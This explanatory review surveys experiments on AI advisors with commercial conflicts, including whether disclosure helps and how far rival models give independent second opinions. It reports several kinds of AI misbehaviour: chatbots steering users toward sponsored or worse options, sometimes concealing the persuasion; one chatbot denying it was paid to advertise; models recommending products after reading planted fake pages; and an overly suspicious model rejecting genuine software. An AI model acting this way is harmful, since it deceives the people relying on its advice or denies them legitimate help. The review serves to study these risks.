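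The same problem can affect an assistant that works for the user and has no conflict of interest of its own. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested AI shopping agents on a website whose operator had an interest in certain products. The site placed these products near the top of the search results with a "sponsored" label, and the agents could sort or filter the results. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product every time when the site was neutral, but only 63.3% of the time when the site had sponsored listings. In another comparison, moving a worse product into a sponsored slot raised its purchases from 0 to 48 out of 60.

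A second advisor can therefore pick up a bias from the material it reads. If a user sends an independent assistant to the first advisor's website, the second opinion may reflect the first advisor's sponsors. Not all commercial signals have the same effect, though. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) studied shopping agents. According to *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), those agents responded differently to sponsored labels than to platform endorsements.

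An agent's advice may also depend on whom it works for. According to *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, Davood Wadi and Yu Ma varied which party an AI shopping agent was assigned to. The title of their 2026 paper, as cited in *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), gives the main finding, that "role assignment induces sponsorship bias". If so, the same model could give biased advice on a booking site and better advice in an app that works for the traveller. The failed requests for an independent advisor show that users can't count on creating that difference themselves.

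### Measuring the effect of a sales message

The flight test counts recommendations, but a message can also sell a product by describing it favourably. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) proposes a way for a travel company to measure this. One model plays the company's travel agent. It is told that the company earns commission, and it writes a message about a package of flights and a hotel. Another model plays the traveller. It reads either this message or a plain list of facts about the same package, and rates how suitable, trustworthy, risky and urgent the offer seems. A fixed formula then combines these ratings with the package's value and price to determine whether the traveller accepts.

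With Qwen-14B as the traveller, the sales message raised acceptance by 7.7 percentage points (11 of 143 cases). With Llama-3.1-8B, the increase was 3.5 points (5 cases), which was not statistically significant, but an extended run with 270 cases showed a significant increase of 3 points.

These figures depend heavily on how Liu set up the test. All 143 cases were close to the point where the traveller would change its choice, so a typical sales message would probably have less effect. The formula also limited the message's influence to 5% of the traveller's budget, or $100 for someone with $2,000 to spend. Changing such limits changed the result, which went as high as 10.5 points. Because the message was compared with a bare list of facts, part of the effect may come from lively writing that would sell a package equally well without a commission.

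The travellers were also models, and Liu leaves open how closely they resemble real customers. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) used 2,012 human participants and found that AI could be highly effective at selling them sponsored products. TourMart's main contribution is a way for a company to find out whether its own assistant is steering people, which it can't learn from sales figures alone. The company keeps the traveller and the package the same and changes only the message.

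### Would a model react to disclosure or to being checked?

Human advisors exaggerated more after disclosing a conflict of interest, and in some experiments they also exaggerated more when the client had a second advisor. The AI models in these tests were never told that the user already knew about the sponsorship or would ask another assistant, so the tests can't show whether the models would also exaggerate more in either situation.

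Steering almost disappeared when users told the model to disregard any instruction to favour sponsors. This revealed that the users suspected a conflict, but it was also an order, which could explain the whole effect. In the booking experiment, Grok 4.1 Fast revealed the sponsorship more often than most models and also praised the sponsored flight the most. This is consistent with moral licensing, in which disclosing a conflict makes an advisor feel freer to give biased advice. But the comparison is between different models, and a model promoting a flight might mention a "partner airline" as an attraction.

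A proper test could add one sentence to the system prompt in the flight test. In one version, the sentence would say that the website tells customers which airlines pay it, and in another, that airlines pay the website but customers don't know. Comparing the two would separate the effect of disclosure from the effect of reminding the model about the money. A third version would say that the customer will ask a rival company's assistant, and a control would add something irrelevant, such as the website's opening hours.

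A choice between two flights would show how often the assistant favours the sponsor, but the human experiments also measured how much advisors exaggerated. The assistant could instead choose from six fares between $600 and $1,600, with commissions that rise with the fare, or estimate what a hotel room is worth. The researchers would also ask the same model for an estimate without a sponsor, just as Cain and colleagues asked advisors for their private estimates.

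The test would need about 390 conversations per condition, rather than the 100 that earlier researchers used, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the steering rate from 50% to 60%. With 100, only a change of about 20 percentage points would be reasonably easy to detect. Models that already steer almost always or almost never would be of little use because their rates could move in only one direction.

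Further versions of the test could help explain any effect. If a model steered customers more after writing the disclosure itself than after the website displayed it, that would suggest it was imitating moral licensing. If it exaggerated more only when told that customers discount sponsored advice, that would suggest it was exaggerating strategically. Researchers could also vary the quality of the rival, because Sah and Loewenstein's advisors exaggerated least when the client could cheaply consult someone who knew the answer.

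If the system prompt says that the user will check the advice, the model might also infer that it is being tested and behave better than it would with a real customer. The researchers could reduce this risk by having the user say something ordinary instead, such as "I'm going to ask another assistant as well". Real users could easily say the same thing. If it reduced steering, it would protect even those who never asked anyone else, but if models reacted as the human advisors sometimes did, users would do better not to mention a second opinion.

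## Experiments on people advised by a chatbot with a hidden or disclosed aim

A biased recommendation does little harm unless people follow it. Researchers have had people talk to chatbots that were given an aim, to measure how often people follow biased recommendations and whether disclosing the aim stops them.

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024) reported that chatbots with a hidden aim could shift shoppers' preferences without the shoppers noticing. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), people discussed financial and emotional problems with either a neutral assistant or one that had a hidden incentive to promote a harmful option. The groups rated the options similarly beforehand. Afterwards, people who had used an assistant with the hidden incentive rated the harmful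 option 0.34 to 0.68 standard deviations higher than the neutral group did, and the best option 0.54 to 0.84 standard deviations lower.

### Choosing a book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 popular titles. A random fifth of the books each person saw were sponsored, so someone unaffected by the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

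Some people used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The others talked to a chatbot that ran on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235b, Claude Opus 4.5 or DeepSeek v3.2. In the mildest version, the chatbot also put sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In the other three versions, its system prompt included an instruction to "strongly nudge the user to select sponsored products". In one of these, users saw a warning that the chatbot would promote some books, and each of those books had a "Sponsored" label. In another, the chatbot also had instructions to hide its persuasion.

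| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Kept the book instead of taking $1 | Change after learning about the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 33.1% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 10.7% | 30.3% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot, persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 37.6% | −5.2 points |
| Chatbot, persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 38.7% | −5.0 points |
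| Chatbot, concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 38.2% | −5.2 points |

Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot did not significantly change the share of people who chose a sponsored book, but instructing the chatbot to persuade more than doubled it. A donation experiment in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that a chatbot without an aim may have little effect on people's choices. People decided how to split a possible £97 prize with a charity after talking to ChatGPT, talking to another person or getting no advice. They rated ChatGPT much more trustworthy than the human advisors, but average donations did not differ significantly between the three groups.

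The five models in the book experiment were about equally persuasive, whereas the models in the flight test differed widely. The book prompt was much more forceful, and two of its three persuasion versions also included a statement that participants had consented to deception. A determined operator may therefore be able to overcome the restraint some models showed in the flight test.

The share who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, but the difference was not statistically significant. The true effect could plausibly range from a fall of about 13 points to a rise of 1. This comparison is also slightly less reliable than the others because Salvi and colleagues tested the labelled version two weeks after they finished testing the unlabelled one.

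The chatbot's tactics may explain why labels had little effect. It wrote about 67 more words on a sponsored book than on the others. But caveats about the other books and flat descriptions of them predicted the choice of a sponsored book better than lavish praise did. The experimenters left the tactics to the models, so this doesn't prove that the tactics caused the choices. If they did, a reader who discounts the praise for a labelled book still has no good reason from the chatbot to choose another.

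When the chatbot had to conceal its persuasion, it criticised the other books less and described them at greater length. This made it less effective, but it still persuaded more people than the neutral version did, and few of them noticed the persuasion.

Salvi and colleagues also asked people who had noticed bias to name the promoted books. Each person's score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias. The average score was 17.9% with open persuasion, 9.5% with concealed persuasion and 35.1% with labels. People who noticed bias usually named the right books, with an average score of 80% in the open version. The difficulty was noticing any bias at all, and a user who suspects nothing has little reason to get a second opinion.

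Even with the warning and labels, 60% said they had noticed no bias. Some may have seen which books were sponsored without thinking the recommendations were biased, so the scores may understate what people knew.

### Learning about the sponsorship afterwards

After choosing a book, people could keep it or take $1 instead. The researchers then explained the experiment, told them which books were sponsored, and offered the same choice again. In the three persuasion versions, the share who kept their book fell by only about 5 percentage points.

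But most people had already taken the dollar, so they had no book to give up. In the version with open persuasion, about 152 people had kept their book, and 26 of them (17%) exchanged it for the money. On the search page, 10 of 133 (8%) did.

Few people changed their minds. Salvi and colleagues think this was because the chatbot had genuinely convinced them, but there are simpler explanations. The sponsored books were a random selection of popular titles, so learning that a book was sponsored was little reason to think it was bad. People also couldn't exchange the book for a different one, only for a dollar, and even someone who regretted the choice might value the book more than that.

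A warning or second opinion that comes after the choice can therefore be too late to help, even if people believe it. For example, a traveller who learns about a commission after buying a ticket can do little about it unless they can cancel for free and compare other fares. A better test of late warnings would let people return to the catalogue and choose again.

The people who had seen labels already knew about the sponsorship, but they changed their minds about as often as those who hadn't seen them. They may have learned only from the researchers' explanation that the chatbot had been trying to manipulate them.

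### Choosing the worse of two funds

People who chose a sponsored book were not necessarily worse off. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, used a choice with a clear right answer. Savers decided how much to invest in each period, then chose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary index but charged different fees. The final payout was

(*x* − *β*)(1 − *α*)*G*,

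where *x* is the amount invested in each period, *β* is the fee for each purchase, *α* is the share of the fund taken as a fee at the end, and *G* depends only on how the index performs.

Suppose fund A charges $1 per purchase and 4% at the end, while fund B charges $4 per purchase and 1% at the end. For someone who invests $200 each period, the fees leave the equivalent of $191.04 per contribution in fund A and $194.04 in fund B, before any growth. Fund B is therefore better for this person, and fund A is better for anyone who invests less than $100 each period, whatever the market does. Savers have to do the calculation to find out which fund is better for them.

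The chatbot, based on GPT-5 mini, promoted a fund chosen at random. When it promoted the better fund, savers were 23.6 percentage points more likely to choose that fund than savers with no advice. When it promoted the worse fund, they were 29.3 points less likely to choose the better one. If both cases are equally common, savers do about as well without the chatbot.

Other savers used a chatbot presented as their bank's assistant and learned that the bank had a financial interest in their decision. This disclosure did not measurably reduce the chatbot's influence.

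Human advisors who earned a commission were less persuasive than the bank's chatbot. When the promoted fund was the worse one, the share of savers who chose the better fund was 13.6 percentage points lower with the chatbot than with a human advisor. Human advisors who reported working as financial advisors were more persuasive than the others, but still less persuasive than the chatbot.

Greubel and colleagues tentatively attribute the chatbot's advantage to better arguments. Part of their evidence is persuasiveness ratings from GPT-5 mini, which also wrote the chatbot's advice, so the ratings may partly reflect the model's bias toward its own style.

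### Disclosing the chatbot's instructions

Disclosure had a much larger effect in an experiment reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026). In the experiment, 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot that argued for it. Everyone used the same chatbot, which its operators presented as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. One group saw no label, and another saw a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI. The third saw that label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method of persuasion and an order to conceal its goal.

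Average support for the policy, on a 0–100 scale, rose by 12.6 points with no label, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 with the instructions. The AI label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98% of each group knew they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% of those who saw no label wrongly remembered seeing a label.

People who read the instructions found the conversation more manipulative, felt colder towards the chatbot and reported more counterarguing, but were not significantly angrier. They also wrote slightly more messages than the group with no label (3.4 versus 3.0), so early exits do not explain the chatbot's loss of influence. But everyone had to complete two rounds of conversation, so the experiment cannot show how many would have refused to talk to the chatbot at all.

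The remaining 6.3 points do not necessarily mean that people discounted the chatbot's arguments too little. Some of the facts and evidence it presented may have been good reasons to change their minds, and a policy question has no known right answer against which to measure error.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that the effect may fade as people get used to such disclosures. An operator could also misreport its instructions, so they argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

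### Why disclosure worked in one experiment and not in others

The most promising explanation is that the experiments disclosed different things. The "Sponsored" label identified the product that someone had paid to promote, and the savers learned that the bank had an interest, but neither disclosure explained how the chatbot would try to persuade people. In the policy experiment, even the people who saw no label knew that a campaign was behind the chatbot, yet the chatbot still had a large effect on them. Its influence fell only among those who also saw its instructions.

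A fourth experiment fits this explanation. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner that said the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner slightly reduced their trust in the chatbot, but had no reliable effect on how right they thought they were or whether they intended to repair the relationship. The results don't rule out a small benefit. The warning described a general tendency, and people may have assumed it applied to others.

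| Experiment | What people learned | Influence without this information | Influence with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Which books the chatbot was promoting | 61.2% chose a sponsored book | 55.5% |
| Funds | The bank had a financial interest | Large | About the same |
| Personal conflicts | The chatbot might flatter them | Not measured separately | No reliable change |
| Policies | They were talking to an AI | Support rose 12.6 points | 13.1 points |
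| Policies | The chatbot's aim and instructions | Support rose 12.6 points | 6.3 points |

Another possible explanation is that the researchers measured influence by which book people chose, which can hide some discounting of the chatbot's praise. Suppose a reader would normally rate a sponsored book at 60 out of 100 and the best alternative at 70, but the chatbot's praise raises the sponsored book to 90. If the reader discounts half of that increase, the sponsored book still rates higher, at 75.

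This can explain why a particular reader doesn't change their choice, but it probably doesn't explain the difference between the experiments. With thousands of readers, some would be close enough to indifferent that a discount would change their choice. In the logit model, a standard model of choice, if readers discounted half of a boost that raises the sponsored share from 20% to 61.2%, the share would rise only to about 39%. The actual share with labels was 55.5%, which corresponds to a discount of only about an eighth.

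The topic may also matter, because many people already have opinions and counterarguments about a public policy but can't easily dispute a chatbot's account of a novel they haven't read. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no significant evidence that the disclosure's effect on counterarguing depended on how much people had supported the policy beforehand. This doesn't settle the question, because people can support a policy without knowing much about it.

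Chance may also account for part of the difference. With the neutral chatbot, 26.8% of people bought sponsored books, so persuasion added 34.4 points. A true reduction of 13 points, which is near the largest consistent with the data, would remove more than a third of that increase. In the policy experiment, the true reduction could plausibly be as small as 4.4 points, which is also about a third of the chatbot's effect there.

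Researchers could test this directly by showing book buyers the sentence in the system prompt that tells the chatbot to nudge them. If far fewer buyers then chose a sponsored book, the content of the disclosure would be the likely explanation. If the number barely changed, the difference between books and policies would look more important.

### What people do when they suspect an advertisement

*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested the advertising chatbot from *Ads that Talk Back* on 179 people, who used it for tasks such as writing meal plans and cover letters. Some received no advertisements, some received unlabelled ones, and some received ones with a small "Sponsored" link below the answer.

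About half of those who received the link did not notice it, and at most four people clicked it. Many people noticed brand names without recognising them as advertising. With GPT-4o, people rated answers with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than answers without advertisements. Some mistook the advertisers' links for references to reliable sources.

The groups had only about 30 people each, which may be too few to detect some real effects, as *Generative AI as a market intermediary* (Holtz, 2026) points out. Holtz, an academic, disclosed part-time paid work for OpenAI. The low number of clicks also reflects one particular label, and a more prominent one might draw more clicks.

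People who became suspicious often raised their suspicions with the chatbot itself. About 18 asked it about the advertisements or told it to remove them. One asked whether it was being paid to advertise, and it answered no. A user who asks the first advisor about its conflict of interest is relying on a source they have begun to doubt, and the advisor's operator may have told it not to answer truthfully. In the unlabelled persuasion versions of the book experiment, the system prompt told the chatbot never to reveal the sponsorship.

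A general sense of being manipulated is also an unreliable warning. In the donation experiment, Maier, Wong and colleagues found that people rated both human and AI advisors as less manipulative when they thought the advisor agreed with them more. A flattering chatbot might therefore arouse less suspicion than one that gives useful criticism.

Only four of the people in Tang and colleagues' experiment mentioned checking the chatbot's answers. None of these experiments shows whether disclosure makes people more likely to consult another source. The book experiment could not test this because participants were asked not to search the web and were forbidden to use other AI tools. Ibrahim and colleagues found that explicit warnings made people slightly less willing to return to the chatbot with similar questions, but did not ask what they would use instead.

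In Sah and Loewenstein's experiments with human advisors, clients who trusted the first advisor less were more likely to buy a second opinion, so a warning that reduces trust might lead more people to seek one. The book experiment could test this by adding a button that sends the same question to a rival assistant and comparing how often people use it with and without labels. A label could be useful if it makes people press the button, even if it doesn't directly change their judgement.

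### Which findings on human advisors recur

People again discounted biased advice too little, most clearly in the fund experiment, where the promoted fund could be strictly worse and disclosure made no measurable difference. In the house-price experiment with human advisors, clients who knew about the conflict discounted about half of the exaggeration. By the rough calculation above, people who saw the book labels discounted much less than half, although choosing a sponsored book was not necessarily a mistake.

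None of these chatbot experiments found that disclosure significantly increased the chatbot's influence. This is limited reassurance, since clients in the coin-jar experiments did worse mainly because advisors exaggerated more after disclosure. In the policy experiment, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr kept the chatbot from knowing which disclosure people had seen, so it could not respond by exaggerating more. The warnings about flattery did not change the chatbot's behavior either.

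The book experiment gives a first hint of how a model might react to labels that disclose sponsorship. In the labelled version, the system prompt told the chatbot that people would see which books were sponsored. The chatbot used almost the same tactics as it did without labels, except that it sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. This suggests that the models did not exaggerate more to make up for the labels. But the chatbot had little room to do so, because it was already instructed to persuade as strongly as it could and praised nearly every sponsored book. A test with a milder instruction would be more informative.

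Requiring disclosure could still make the advice worse if it changes how the operator has the chatbot persuade people. With concealed persuasion, 40.7% of people chose a sponsored book, compared with 55.5% with open persuasion and labels, a significant difference. An operator that has to label its sponsors might see no reason to be subtle and switch to open persuasion. Users would then know more about the sponsorship but choose sponsored products more often. The researchers chose the chatbot's instructions in this experiment, so it doesn't show whether real companies would respond this way.

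In Sah, Loewenstein and Cain's lottery experiments, disclosure made clients more uncomfortable about refusing the advice. The chatbot experiments measured trust, warmth and anger, but not this discomfort, so they did not test whether disclosure adds pressure to comply. People also made their choices online, with no advisor present to disappoint.

The fund experiment comes closest to recreating this pressure, because another participant played the bank and received a bonus if the saver chose the promoted fund. Disclosing the bank's interest had no net effect, but savers may still have felt the pressure, since greater scepticism and a reluctance to deprive someone of a bonus could have cancelled each other out.

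Researchers could separate the two by repeating the lottery experiment with a chatbot. In one version, the chatbot would say in a friendly voice that its company earns money if the user picks the worse lottery. In another, a plain notice beside the conversation would give the same information. Some people would tell the chatbot their decision, and others would enter it on a separate page. If more people chose the worse lottery after the chatbot's disclosure than after the notice, especially when they had to tell the chatbot their decision, social pressure would be the likely cause.

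## How independent rival models are of each other

People often fail to notice a chatbot's bias, so they may need a rival model's answer to reveal it. This works only if the rival doesn't give the same bad answer, and there are four common reasons it might. The two models may have learned from similar text by similar methods. They may read the same web pages before answering. The same advertisers may pay both operators. Or the user may paste the first model's answer into the second, which then defers to it.

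Shared advertisers give both operators the same incentive, while the other causes of similarity between rival models mostly lead to shared mistakes. A rival without a sponsor lacks that incentive but can still make the same mistakes. Suppose a booking site's assistant recommends a $1,350 flight to Mumbai over a $600 one and says both tickets include a free checked bag, although the $600 ticket no longer does. An assistant that earns nothing from airlines may well recommend the $600 ticket and still repeat the outdated claim about the bag.

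### Correcting agreement for chance

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Suppose each answers 90% of questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82%. Now suppose that their results on a real test match on 90%. The usual correction divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance:

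(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

A score of 0 means the models' errors coincide no more often than independent errors would, and 1 means they always coincide. In this example, both models are wrong on 5% of questions, five times the rate for independent errors. Each would catch only half of the other's mistakes, even though their 90% agreement looks only slightly higher than the 82% expected from independent errors.

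This score counts two different wrong answers as a match, although a user who saw both would notice the disagreement. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a measure, CAPA, that counts only identical answers as agreement. With four options per question, the two models would choose the same wrong option by chance on only 0.3% of questions. CAPA also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so a narrow preference counts for less than a confident one.

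### Mistakes that models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. On the HELM leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models chose wrong answers at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

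After allowing for other factors, models from the same company shared more wrong answers, but only by 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. More accurate models also shared more wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

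Some wrong answers are tempting to anyone, including people, so part of the models' agreement on wrong answers beyond what random choice would produce may come from the questions rather than from similar training. Whatever the cause, a user gets no warning when two assistants give the same wrong answer.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of the trend.

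More recent models also share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better in 400 pairs with a known answer. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The researchers convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

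*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4,

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation. A majority vote of the three was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than one judge. On 300 pairs from another dataset, the judges averaged 71% and their majority vote only 68%.

Mistakes in the answer key could account for much of the correlation, because each one makes every judge that answers correctly look wrong on the same pair. If the key were wrong for 4% of the pairs, judges of this accuracy whose real mistakes were independent would still show a correlation of about 0.43. Hossain and colleagues found that deliberately corrupting up to 10% of the key hardly changed the correlation among ten weaker models. But weaker models make many more mistakes of their own, so this test is weak evidence about the strongest ones.

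Other tests suggest that no number of second opinions would catch every error. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on 17 of them (5.2%). In a smaller pool of 15 models, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.46 between families, so switching families helped only a little.

Even when one of the models is right, the user has to work out which one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

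Independence also depends on the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.74 between the forecasting errors of Claude and Gemini models on 568 questions. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, since every forecaster will miss an event that nobody could foresee. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's deviations on 62 other tasks, while the average correlation among eight other models was 0.90. A user therefore can't assume that because two assistants disagree usefully about one subject, they will do so about another.

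### Why accuracy can matter more than difference

A second advisor's error rate limits how often both advisors can be wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the example of one model that is wrong 10% of the time and another that is wrong 5% of the time. Both are wrong 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent, and at most 5% of the time however much their errors overlap. A very accurate second advisor is therefore a good check even if the first advisor also gets wrong every question that the second one does.

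Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, using the models' internal activity to determine which claims they accepted. Errors were less correlated between models from different families (0.26) than between models from the same family (0.36). But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%, and with another method of reading the internal activity it was slightly higher, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. The share varied much more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%.

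They also describe a way to catch errors without knowing the right answer. If a model agrees that 61 is smaller than 72 and also agrees that it is larger, at least one of those answers must be wrong. A traveller could ask whether hotel A is closer to the station than hotel B, then ask in a new conversation whether B is closer than A. A yes to both would reveal an error. Consistent answers would prove little, because a model that mixed up the two hotels could still answer consistently.

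### Agreement on brands

Recommendations, unlike exam questions, often depend on judgement. Żatuchin (2026), in *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?*, put 250 business and shopping questions to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and the search service Perplexity. In February 2026, the brand named most often was the same across all three for 57.2% of the questions. In September, it was the same for 60.8%, which is more than chance would produce.

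These figures probably overstate agreement, because Żatuchin counted only ten chosen brands per industry and named some of them in 55 of the questions. Żatuchin also has a company in this field. In September, the GPT and Gemini models, which answered without searching the web, agreed with each other more than either did with Perplexity. Models can therefore favour the same brands without reading the same pages when they answer. They may also be right to agree, since the best-known brand may be the best.

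The lists differ more below the top brand. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT and Claude on 215 commercial questions. The researchers work for a company with an interest in how AI recommends brands. Of the brands that either assistant recommended, about 35% appeared in both lists. When the researchers asked the same assistant twice, the overlap was still only 50–61%. Much of the apparent disagreement between rivals may therefore be ordinary variation in each assistant's answers.

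### The same web pages

Many assistants search the web before they answer, so a false page can mislead two models that have little else in common. But the sources they display suggest that they read different pages. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* reports that ChatGPT and Gemini shared an average of 5.4% of the websites they displayed for the same shopping question, and shared none in 76.7% of comparisons.

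Differences in the websites that rival assistants display are weaker evidence of independence than they look. An assistant may read pages it doesn't display, and different websites can repeat the same claim. OpenAI and Google both have agreements for live access to Reddit's data. Even ChatGPT's public version and OpenAI's developer interface shared only 12% of their displayed websites when they received the same questions almost simultaneously.

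A dishonest seller can also publish the same claim on several websites. Chen, Ren and colleagues tested this with 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology (*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, 2026). They inserted fabricated pages promoting a product or service into stored search results and recorded whether each model recommended it. The table gives the average recommendation rate across six methods of deception and the rates for the two most effective. In one, three apparently separate sources praised the product. In the other, a fake authority praised it, a fake review cited the authority, and a forum post cited both.

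| Model | All six methods | Three separate fake sources | Fake authority with citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.8% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6.4% | 9.1% | 22.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7.2% | 2.3% | 29.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.6% | 9.1% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 14.4% | 29.5% | 40.9% |
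| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 29.5% | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 34.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8% | 45.5% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 72.7% | 65.9% |

These rates imply that some rivals would have confirmed the deception. With the fake authority and citations, Gemini 3.5 Flash recommended the product for 33 of the 44 questions and DeepSeek V4 Flash for 27, so both must have recommended it for at least 16 of the same questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have contradicted them on all of those questions.

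The models treated pages with a common origin as separate pieces of evidence. Gemini 3 Flash recommended the product 39% of the time with one fake source, 55% with two different ones and 77% with three, but repeating one source made little difference. A user who takes two assistants' agreement as confirmation makes the same mistake if both assistants relied on the same seller's pages.

The experiment assumed that the seller's pages were already in the search results, but getting them there may be difficult in practice. GPT-5.4 mini was one of the models tested, and it also wrote the fake pages and judged the answers. Claude Opus 4.7 checked some of its verdicts and agreed with all of those it checked.

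A model that resists fake products can still be an unreliable check on other advice. When the fake pages promoted add-ons for AI agents, GPT-5.4 mini recommended installing an invented one in 17 of 18 cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did, but in a separate test without fake pages, it rejected genuine software or the add-ons for it in 8 of 10 cases. An overly suspicious second advisor could lead a user to reject good advice.

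This can happen even if neither assistant's operator has a conflict of interest. The seller pays for the pages but pays the operators nothing, so an operator's promise to take no advertising would not protect the user.

### The same advertisers

Advertisers can also reach several assistants openly by paying the services the assistants consult. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) studied servers that AI agents can call for information through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. They found evidence of advertisements in 579 (0.57%) of the 101,363 servers they could examine.

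The researchers identified 173 advertising networks that target AI agents, but only 10 server descriptions mentioned one of these networks. Of the 5,163 advertisements they traced, 54% were inserted by the server's operator and 4% came from outside services or third-party content. The source of the rest was unknown. So far, there is little sign that a few networks supply most of the advertisements on these servers.

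Two assistants could still receive the same advertisements if they call the same server. When Pouryousef and colleagues repeated a query, the server usually returned almost the same set. Only 9.3% of the advertisements had an explicit sponsored label, so an assistant with no sponsor of its own might pass on an unlabeled one as an ordinary result.

None of this shows that one advertising network supplies several of the large consumer chatbots, and nobody seems to have published data on how often the same advertiser pays more than one chatbot company. An airline or hotel chain could also buy ads from each company separately, without a shared network.

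### Pasting in the first answer

When a user pastes one assistant's answer into another, the second answer is no longer independent. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, tested five models, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6. The models answered questions using documents or databases, with and without a message containing another model's answer.

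After seeing the message, the models abandoned 297 of the 2,667 answers they would otherwise have got right (11.1%), and 32% in one combination of model and task. Many of the messages were correct, so the rate for wrong messages alone must be higher. The researchers examined 82 of the changed answers closely, and in 77 the model had adopted the exact wrong answer in the message. A user who pasted in the first assistant's answer would then see the two assistants agree, when separate conversations would have shown that they disagreed.

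Several obvious remedies failed. Models still gave way when they had answered the question before seeing the message. Calling the message an unverified tool output made no measurable difference, and neither did telling the model to prioritize the evidence.

But when the messages were right, removing them reduced accuracy by 21 to 25 percentage points. Someone who wants the best single answer may therefore do better by pasting the first advisor's answer into the second, while someone who suspects the first advisor should ask the second without showing it that answer. A user who wants the assistants to debate, as the experts do in Krishna and Morgan's model, should first save each one's independent answer.

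Several matching answers can be even harder to resist. In Qu, Fu and Hu's *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), four small open-weight models answered multiple-choice questions and then saw answers from six simulated peers. The models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers when three of the peers were right, and 62.9% when all six gave the same wrong answer. Unanimous correct peers had less influence, raising the share of wrong answers that the models corrected from 32.7% to 51.5%. Qwen2.5-7B gave way to unanimous wrong peers 95.5% of the time, while Gemma-2-9B did so 18.4% of the time.

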